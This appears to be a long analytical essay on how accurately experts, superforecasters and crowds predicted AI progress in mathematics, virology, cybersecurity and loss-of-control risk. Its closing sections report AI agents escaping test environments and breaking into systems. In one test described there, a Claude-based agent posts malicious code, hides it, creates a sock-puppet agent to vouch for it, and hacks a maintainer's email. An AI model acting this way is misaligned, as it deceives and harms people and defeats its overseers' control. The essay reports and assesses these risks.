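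A bigger problem for the test is that its AI experts were insiders in AI but not members of the research program that language models displaced. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes them as experts in domains relevant to existential risk. That criterion probably brought in many people who already took powerful AI seriously and few who had built careers on grammars or statistical translation. Their scores suggest that knowing about AI helped, but offer almost no evidence on whether twenty years of work on parsers made forecasts worse.

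Both the experts and the superforecasters almost certainly far underestimated the cost of the most expensive AI training run in 2030, which they predicted would be $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, estimated in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader who checked the tournament's full report, the experts started much higher than the superforecasters but lowered their forecasts after the two groups discussed the question. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by less. The discussion seems to have made the better-informed experts less accurate.

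The institute also looked for a link between accuracy and views on long-term danger. It sorted participants into four groups by score and found that the most and least accurate groups held similar views on the risks humanity faces by 2100, with all correlations close to zero. The scores therefore don't show whose warnings to trust, and 38 questions, several of them about energy and weapons, are a weak basis for judging anyone's view of the next 75 years in any case.

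### Researchers whose own methods were winning

Machine-learning researchers are a useful comparison group because they had committed to neural networks, the approach that produced language models. If forecasters underestimated AI progress because they were attached to a losing research program, these researchers should not have underestimated it.

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, paid for a contest in which superforecasters predicted scores a year ahead.

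The superforecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from about 7% to about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Their caution had some basis, since the MATH paper had warned that larger models were improving on the benchmark only slowly. Steinhardt, an insider, had expected even lower MATH scores, so the outside group was slightly more accurate than he was. His impression was that most of his colleagues expected less still.

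Steinhardt tried again in mid-2022, within a year of making a forecast that proved wrong. The following July, the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his new forecasts for MATH and MMLU, close to the middle of what he had expected.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences about their expectations for AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing an essay for a high school history class.

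In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 review for the magazine Asterisk, Scott Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right". Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had correctly forecast 2023 for the history essay.

That verdict slightly overstates the researchers' accuracy. Planned Obsolescence points out that games and robotics had moved more slowly than they expected, while language and programming had moved faster, so opposite errors canceled out. Also, Alexander could count a forecast as too late only once AI had reached the milestone. The 2016 group expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. Nobody could mark that forecast wrong in 2023, but AI proved such theorems in 2026.

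About 740 researchers answered the same questions in summer 2022, and their forecasts were much less accurate. By the time of Alexander's review, nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and none later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Three had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median forecast was 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

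Forecasters who predicted the poker result after it had already happened were not paying attention. They hadn't heard of it, so they can't have weighed it and explained it away.

Alexander suspects that many of the researchers were picking a number of years that sounded reasonable. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and the hardest about fifty. This worked in 2016 but failed in 2022, when the medium tasks were months away. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but when the survey asked about every occupation instead, the median was 2138. Researchers relying on a considered theory of intelligence would be unlikely to give answers 77 years apart to two versions of one question, so loyalty to such a theory probably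 explains little of what they said.

ChatGPT led AI researchers to expect faster progress. In October 2023, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected responses from 2,778 researchers. Their median date for machines that outdo people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 the year before, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which also warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI. If they do, the field as a whole was even slower to expect such machines than the survey suggests.

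The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had believed that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and he said AI progress had "completely caught me off guard". That progress challenged his view of the mind. But Yoshua Bengio, who had spent decades developing neural networks, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that ChatGPT and similar systems had surprised him too.

### A crowd that moved before the field did

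The best evidence in favor of outsiders comes from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast and the combined estimate gives more weight to people with better records. One of its questions is when a single AI system will be able to pass a college admission test, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and hold a convincing conversation. According to Alexander, the forecast started at 2055, dropped to 2033 after GPT-3, and then rose by about 15 years. It fell steeply around April 2022 and stayed down, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it.

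Most commenters on the site attributed the 2022 drop to PaLM, a language model from Google. PaLM used much the same methods as GPT-3 with more computing power, and it improved about as much as earlier work on scaling had predicted. One user wrote that progress no longer depended on theoretical breakthroughs. Within two months, most of the NLP researchers in Michael and colleagues' survey rejected the survey's strong claim about scaling.

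The contrast is suggestive because the language researchers could also have read the paper on language models that the crowd responded to. But the two groups were answering different questions, and people who forecast AI in their spare time are unlikely to be typical outsiders.

The crowd's record was not good either. If its later estimate was right, its estimate three years earlier was about 25 years off, and Alexander found no real reason for the 15 years it added back after GPT-3. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus forecasts outperformed a simple statistical formula by less for AI than they did on average.

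### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, AI Impacts again surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, the same month that OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

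Todd (2026) compares this result with other forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd writes about AI and joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025. The panel is a three-year project that regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

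These forecasts cover different periods, so to compare them it helps to convert each one to a yearly probability. If that probability is the same every year, a 60% chance of success within 15 years is equivalent to about 6% a year, because the chance of 15 years without success is then 0.94¹⁵, or about 40%.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Equivalent yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
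| Expert panel | 2025 | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 | 3% |

The panel's figure is higher partly because its question was easier, since it counted substantial help. Most people who expected AI to keep improving would also have put the chance for the first year below the average. All of these forecasts therefore implied that a solution by September 2026 was very unlikely.

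Many of the panel members who gave low forecasts thought such problems needed deep conceptual breakthroughs that the current kind of AI couldn't make, a claim about the nature of AI that is close to its critics' core assumptions. Many also pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Someone with no opinion about AI could have been just as cautious based on that track record. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

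In Todd's wider scoring, which covers about 18 months of progress, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company heads predicted would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Models reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

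Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might match people at most tasks by 2030, so he had something to gain from this conclusion. But he says his own forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, which makes his scoring more believable.

The company leaders' good score is harder to interpret. They see new models before anyone else, but they also have the most invested in rapid progress, so the score could come from knowledge or from a bias that happened to match events. A person who always predicts fast progress will do well in any period when progress is fast. Herbert Simon was also an insider when he made his failed twenty-year forecast in 1965.

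### Forecasts that came close

One large group of forecasters predicted results on most benchmarks well. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI's results for 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed their forecasts a year later.

| Question | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
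| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

This initially seems to support the investment explanation. Only about 15% of the respondents claimed more than five years' experience in AI, so few had invested much in older methods, and the respondents' forecasts were far better than those of the superforecasters in 2022.

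But they had other advantages. They were looking one year ahead, half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and some of them answered after OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, with the o3 announcement partway through. Among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 had already been surpassed by the end of 2024, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. The impressive 40% was therefore due in large part to people who had seen o3.

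Respondents who expected machines to outdo people by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The respondents were unusually bullish as a group, but they still guessed only about half the true revenue.

Some insiders have predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In October, Todd estimated it at 70% to 90%, which still made the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at.

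### The choice of scale

Forecasters can also misread benchmark scores, regardless of their careers or theories of language. Todd says he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects scores to rise by equal steps in percentage points will underestimate future progress while scores are low.

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025. In August 2025, Todd had forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. A forecaster who waited until the end of 2025 to predict the September 2026 score would have been forecasting nine months ahead.

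The score rose 38 points in thirteen months, or about 2.9 points a month. At that rate, it would rise another 26 points in the next nine months, to 66%.

The alternative is to work with odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 40% means 2 to 3. The odds therefore grew about 33-fold in thirteen months. At the same rate they would grow about 11-fold in nine months:

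33^(9/13) ≈ 11

(2 ÷ 3) × 11 ≈ 7.4

Odds of 7.4 to 1 correspond to a score of 88%. The second method follows a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because it multiplies the odds by the same amount over equal periods. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%, so the second method missed by 6 percentage points and the first by 28.

Log-odds turned out to be the better scale, but that was much harder to know before the result was in. The choice of starting point matters just as much. If the forecaster starts from o3's 24% in December 2024 instead of the earlier 2%, a straight line gives 52% and a line in log-odds gives 54%. Both are far too low, and no change of scale would have fixed that, because progress sped up.

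The same kind of reasoning also misled some of AI Digest's respondents on SWE-Bench Verified. They predicted a score of about 90%, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve, but the score reached only 81%.

### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026, some of the people best known for predicting rapid AI progress announced that they had underestimated its speed. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

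In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Before the revision, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the odds of its arrival before 2029 at 50%. They name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

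This was the third time in 2026 that they moved their forecasts earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their forecasts for fully automated programming in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo's moving from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their reasons were a faster trend in the length of tasks AI could complete and how impressive they found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the August revision, moved the dates only slightly earlier.

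A forecaster who uses all the available evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Three revisions in a row in the same direction could be chance. But the published researchers and the Metaculus crowd also ended up with earlier dates than they started with, which suggests that many forecasters gave new evidence too little weight.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several other people who revised their forecasts, including the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030.

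The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks people are overreacting to METR's findings on how fast AI is automating AI research. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed those findings, but grew less comfortable with the position he had endorsed. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence mostly do so because they think AI will struggle in fields where data is hard to collect, however good it becomes at improving itself. They would have expected METR's result to be about equally likely whether or not superintelligence is near, so they have little reason to change their forecasts. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration.

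His argument is a good reason not to treat the report as proof of imminent superintelligence. It is a weaker defense of earlier forecasts about AI research itself, which METR measured and the AI Futures Project had thought so unlikely.

### Investment, caution or a shared mistake

Judging by the scores, investment in older methods was probably not the main cause of the underestimate. Superforecasters had no such investment and did worse than the AI experts. Machine-learning researchers underestimated progress even though they had invested in the approach that succeeded. The AI Futures Project, which is known for predicting rapid progress, also underestimated it in 2026.

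Reasonable caution explains the early misses better than the later ones. In 2021 it was reasonable to doubt that MATH scores would jump, given what the benchmark's creators had found. After the jump, a cautious forecaster should have expected further gains, as Steinhardt did. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered months after the score had reached 50%, when caution was no longer justified, and their MATH forecasts were still far too low.

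A mistake shared by nearly everyone best explains the whole record. People assumed that AI would improve at a familiar pace, read scores on the wrong scale, or gave dates that merely sounded sensible. Someone with no stake in the outcome could make any of these errors. Superforecasters and biologists later made a similar mistake about AI's results on virology tests.

However, the scores don't rule out that investment in older methods biased the NLP researchers, because the insiders and outsiders here differed in what they knew as well as in what they had to lose. Suppose that outsiders give rapid progress a probability of 10%, that knowledge of AI raises an expert's probability by 20 percentage points, and that a career in older methods lowers it by 10. Experts with such careers would give 20%, so they would still outscore the superforecasters, but their probability would be a third lower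 than the 30% they would have given without that investment.

To separate the two effects, we would need forecasts from researchers with equal knowledge but different amounts to lose. The 2022 tournament did not group its experts this way, and the AI Impacts surveys drew mostly on machine-learning conferences, where few people worked on parsers. The best evidence about the researchers most invested in the older program is still what they told Michael and colleagues in 2022 and their later recollections.

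## Expert judgments of biological and cyber risk from AI

Governments rely on experts to judge how close AI is to having abilities that could enable mass harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In 2025, experts on biological risk expected AI to need at least five more years to match top virologists on a written test, but it did so within months. However, they greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

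### A test that AI passed five years early

The Virology Capabilities Test covers what to do when an experiment with a virus goes wrong. Its 322 questions come from a project with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, according to the forum post *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*.

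In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters of when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most predicted this would happen after 2030, but o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

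Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The superforecasters, who had no professional pride at stake, gave similar dates, and they had made the same kind of mistake about mathematics benchmarks in 2022. Any reluctance among virologists to believe that a machine could soon troubleshoot experiments better than a colleague therefore probably does not fully explain the mistake. The test was also new, so the forecasters probably had few earlier scores from which to project a trend.

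The scoring makes AI's lead look larger than it is. Each question offers several statements, and a test-taker must pick all the correct ones and none of the wrong ones, so a nearly right answer earns nothing. Suppose every question has five statements and a test-taker's errors on them are independent. Someone who judges 74% of the statements correctly would get 0.74⁵, or 22%, of the questions right, while someone who judges 85% correctly would get 44%, twice as many.

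Models have continued to improve. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that its model scored 52% on the text-only questions, compared with 21.1% for human experts. That score tied for third among the 13 models tested.

### From a test score to a risk

Experts and superforecasters in the 2025 study also estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top virology team. The superforecasters' answers were similar. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, since each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated a comparable rise, from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, if AI spread the relevant skills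 widely.

Probabilities this small can still justify precautions, and the experts thought precautions would reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, their median estimate of the probability was 1.25%. In the same scenario, it fell to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

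The condition attached to the 1.5% estimate had already been met when the institute published it. Later in 2025 the institute asked another 77 forecasters, most of them experts, about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median answer was again 0.3%.

Perhaps the second group hadn't heard about o3's result, or had but thought the test was a poor guide to danger. The two groups also differed, and the later question counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But the comparison suggests that saying "if AI could do this, I would worry" only weakly commits people to worrying once it can. Asking about a hypothetical result invites people to treat it as important. Once a model achieves it, they can easily find reasons it matters less than they thought. Some of those reasons may be good, and the next study provided one.

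### The laboratory trial

Uplift is the measured improvement in what people can do with an AI system, compared with similar people without one. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, measured it in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 beginners, most of them undergraduates, spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged their results did not know who had used AI.

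Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 finished the three core tasks (5.2%). Of the 76 without, 5 did (6.6%).

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | With LLMs | Second figure ÷ first |
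|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

The trial is better evidence about how often beginners succeed than about how much AI helps them. Since 4 of 77 succeeded, the true success rate for people like these, with these models, is probably between about 1% and 13%. That rules out the 27% and 40% forecasts and makes 16% unlikely. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The doubling most forecasters expected is still possible.

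Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. The actual rates were much lower, and at those rates a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can change such a result. If two more people in the LLM group had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8%.

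Other measures suggested some benefit. The LLM group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing the data, which makes it less reliable than one chosen in advance.

The comparison between groups of forecasters is also uncertain. The clearest difference was between virologists and everyone else in their forecasts of the LLM group's success rate, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6.5% of the time, so none of the comparisons met the usual 5% standard. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, superforecasters had the lowest forecasts and virologists the highest more than 75% of the time. The forecasts also covered a single trial, so the result is only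 modest evidence that superforecasters are better than virologists at forecasting such trials.

### Why a better test score did not help beginners much

The written test measures how well a model answers a clear question from an expert. A beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and do the lab work by hand. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. People who used LLMs more were no more likely to succeed at growing human cells, the only task the researchers could analyze this way.

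Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while those with LLMs became less convinced that the LLMs had helped. Like the forecasters, the participants without access overestimated how useful the LLMs were.

The same gap has appeared in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models working alone identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them.

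Test scores can therefore rise faster than experts expect while the benefit to beginners stays smaller than they expect. Forecasters who treated the score as a measure of what a beginner could now do would have predicted the rise in scores too late and overestimated the risk from beginners in the laboratory.

### Virologists and beginners

The virologists' largest error was predicting that 30% of beginners would finish without an LLM, more than four times the actual figure. Their two medians imply that LLMs would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to the 1.4 that the pooled analysis later estimated. They may have been the most accurate of the three groups on how much difference AI would make.

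The virologists seem to have overestimated how many beginners would succeed because they had forgotten how hard the work is for someone new to it. Loyalty to a theory should have produced the opposite error. Many people who do hands-on laboratory work believe that the craft takes years to learn, and professional pride would encourage that belief. Virologists who held it should have predicted that almost no beginners would succeed.

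Moderate errors in estimating a beginner's chance of completing each step can also produce a very wrong forecast for a job with several steps. If a beginner has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three is 6.4%. Someone who puts each chance at 67% will predict 30%. The real tasks differed in difficulty and weren't independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

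The trial's planners made a similar mistake after consulting experts and running pilot tests. They also misjudged which parts would be hard. They expected beginners to struggle with growing human cells, which depends on clean technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it.

### After the result

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters what had happened and asked them again about the risk of a major outbreak. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a reasonable response, because the trial was small and the models it tested would soon be out of date.

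The forecasters also came to agree much more closely. When asked what share of the LLM group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, the middle half of them answered between 6% and 7.5%. The median answer for 2030 was 11%.

This agreement may not mean that the forecasters had become more accurate. They had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, and discussion in the 2022 tournament seems to have made the better-informed experts less accurate about the cost of training AI. A repeat trial of the same size could easily produce a result of 3% or 11% by chance. The forecasters may also have relied too heavily on the 2025 figure after being too optimistic about the LLM group once, just as many of them had relied too heavily on AI's past progress on benchmarks.

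The forecasters' median estimate of the annual risk would, however, rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people with LLMs succeeded and only 5% of those without. People who disagreed about the danger thus accepted the trial's measurement as relevant, and their estimates were notably closer together once they had seen the result and one another's forecasts.

### Uplift studies in 2026

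The size of the uplift depends heavily on whether the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people with little knowledge of biology on eight sets of written and programming tasks. Participants with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without, but they did worse than the models alone, much like the people in the medical study. Ten participants with no scientific background did most of the written work, so the study covers few people relative to its number of questions.

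A reanalysis of the Active Site trial suggests that even the laboratory result depended partly on participants' work at the computer. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a planning step in which participants chose what to combine and how. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the LLM group as choosing correctly because the right items were among those they requested, but only 29 had used a combination and method that could work.

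Twelve people went on to succeed at that task. That is 21% of the 56, which makes lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle, but 41% of the 29 who planned correctly. The higher figure is an upper estimate, since people who planned correctly may also have been more careful workers, but the explanation still depends heavily on how someone counts the failures.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and handled vague questions poorly. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what beginners could do with current models, and Hong and colleagues themselves advised against using it to estimate the worst case.

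It also shows that the virology test had missed a weakness in planning, since the best models outscored virologists on the test in 2025 but still failed at a planning task that required no physical work. Test makers have begun to respond to such gaps. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from the tidy charts in scientific papers may leave out failed experiments and conflicting observations.

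### The dispute about tacit knowledge

Experts' investment in a position is a more plausible source of error in the argument about tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words and learned mostly by practice. Some specialists have long argued that the need for such skill keeps biological weapons out of amateurs' reach. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, calls it the missing factor in assessments of biological risk from AI, arguing that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship rather than reading.

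Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers very different skills. They think people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks but need years to develop expert judgment, and that treating the two as one barrier makes the barrier look stronger than it is.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Scholars who have built their work on tacit knowledge have a reason to see it behind every laboratory failure. Jia and her co-authors work for SecureBio, which helped build the virology test and needs people to take the danger seriously. But the main problem is that "tacit knowledge" can explain any result. Scholars can say that beginners failed because they lacked it, or that they succeeded because the task didn't need much of it. Lakatos called this kind of adjustment degenerating.

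Jia and colleagues divide the skills by how long they take to learn, which makes the claim testable. The trial gives each side some support. Most people in both groups learned to grow cells without a teacher, which fits Jia and colleagues' view, but few finished all the core tasks. According to the notebooks, bad advice caused some of the problems that looked like a lack of manual skill. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help more than further argument, because better advice should raise the success rate substantially if bad advice was the main obstacle, but only slightly if lack of manual skill was.

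### How security professionals received AI-found flaws

In computer security, a person can often check an AI system's claim within hours by running the code. The best-documented example is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has maintained it and written about it since the 1990s.

In 2025, people were sending the project large numbers of vulnerability reports produced with AI, and many described flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg called it "death by a thousand slops", according to AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. The project paid for confirmed vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to submit anything plausible, and its small team had to read every report. The project eventually stopped paying for vulnerabilities.

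But Stenberg also credited good results. While he was still complaining about worthless reports, the security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find about 50 real bugs in curl. The Swedish electronics journal Elektroniktidningen described Stenberg as astonished. He had objected, rightly at the time, to people who did not check what AI gave them, but he had never claimed that AI could not find bugs.

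The reports then improved quickly. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg dated the start of what he called "high quality chaos" to about March 2026. "Less slop but lots of reports. Many of them really good," he wrote in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted in early April. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, says that an informal poll found the same trend at dozens of projects, including Linux and Firefox. The respondents are not a fair sample of the profession, but their projects include some of the most important in open source.

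By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. According to AISLE, the paid program had taken seven years to produce the same number. All of the hundreds of reports from the most recent months had involved AI to some extent.

Stenberg had as much reason as anyone to resist the findings. Each confirmed flaw was in a program he had spent nearly thirty years on, and each report added work for a team he described as close to its limit. He accepted the flaws anyway, as mathematicians accepted proofs that made their own work obsolete, and in both cases anyone could check the result.

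Some people told Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI, on ethical grounds. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from that autumn, he replied that ignoring real flaws because of how someone had found them would not make users any safer. He also noticed that many users still thought curl was suffering from invented reports, about half a year after these had practically stopped. Few of those users had any stake in the matter. The complaints of 2025 had probably just reached more people than the news that the problem had changed.

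### Counting flaws and estimating danger

Even when each report is easy to check, the overall usefulness of a tool is harder to measure. In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
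| Completely wrong | 1 |

The team judged only 11% of the reports to be actual vulnerabilities, but 91% identified something to fix, so the results can fairly be cited in support of either skepticism or enthusiasm. The one completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The verdicts also depend on the threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which the overworked team had recently raised.

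Neither percentage measures the danger to the public. Most of the flaws AI found in curl were minor, and some required combinations of options that nobody would use in practice. A few were more serious, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, explained that the project had brought its October release forward because of one significant flaw. Because curl is unusually well tested, AI may find worse problems in less thoroughly tested software.

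Forecasters also underestimated AI's cyber abilities, by 20 percentage points on the security benchmark Cybench in 2025. But Cybench, like the virology test, measures the ability to solve set problems, and real attackers need more than that. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had left test environments and broken into other systems, which is more direct evidence of what the agents can do. But these break-ins don't show how much more damage a criminal could do with AI than without it. Measuring that would take a trial like Active Site's, comparing how well people with and without AI attack a practice network.

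## The dispute over loss of control and what each side has invested

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Nobody can test for it the way Active Site tested beginners in a laboratory, because a full test would require the disaster to happen. Experts therefore rely more on argument than they do for biological or cyber risk, and they disagree far more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who put it below 1% in 2023.

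### The main positions

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and that anyone who wants to stop them is as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano considers a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

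A week later he told an interviewer that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wants AI companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, and admits that few people share this view.

Christiano's evidence includes the many mathematical results that autumn and METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic. He also described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Shivaune Field (2026) recounts in *'Sock puppets'*. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

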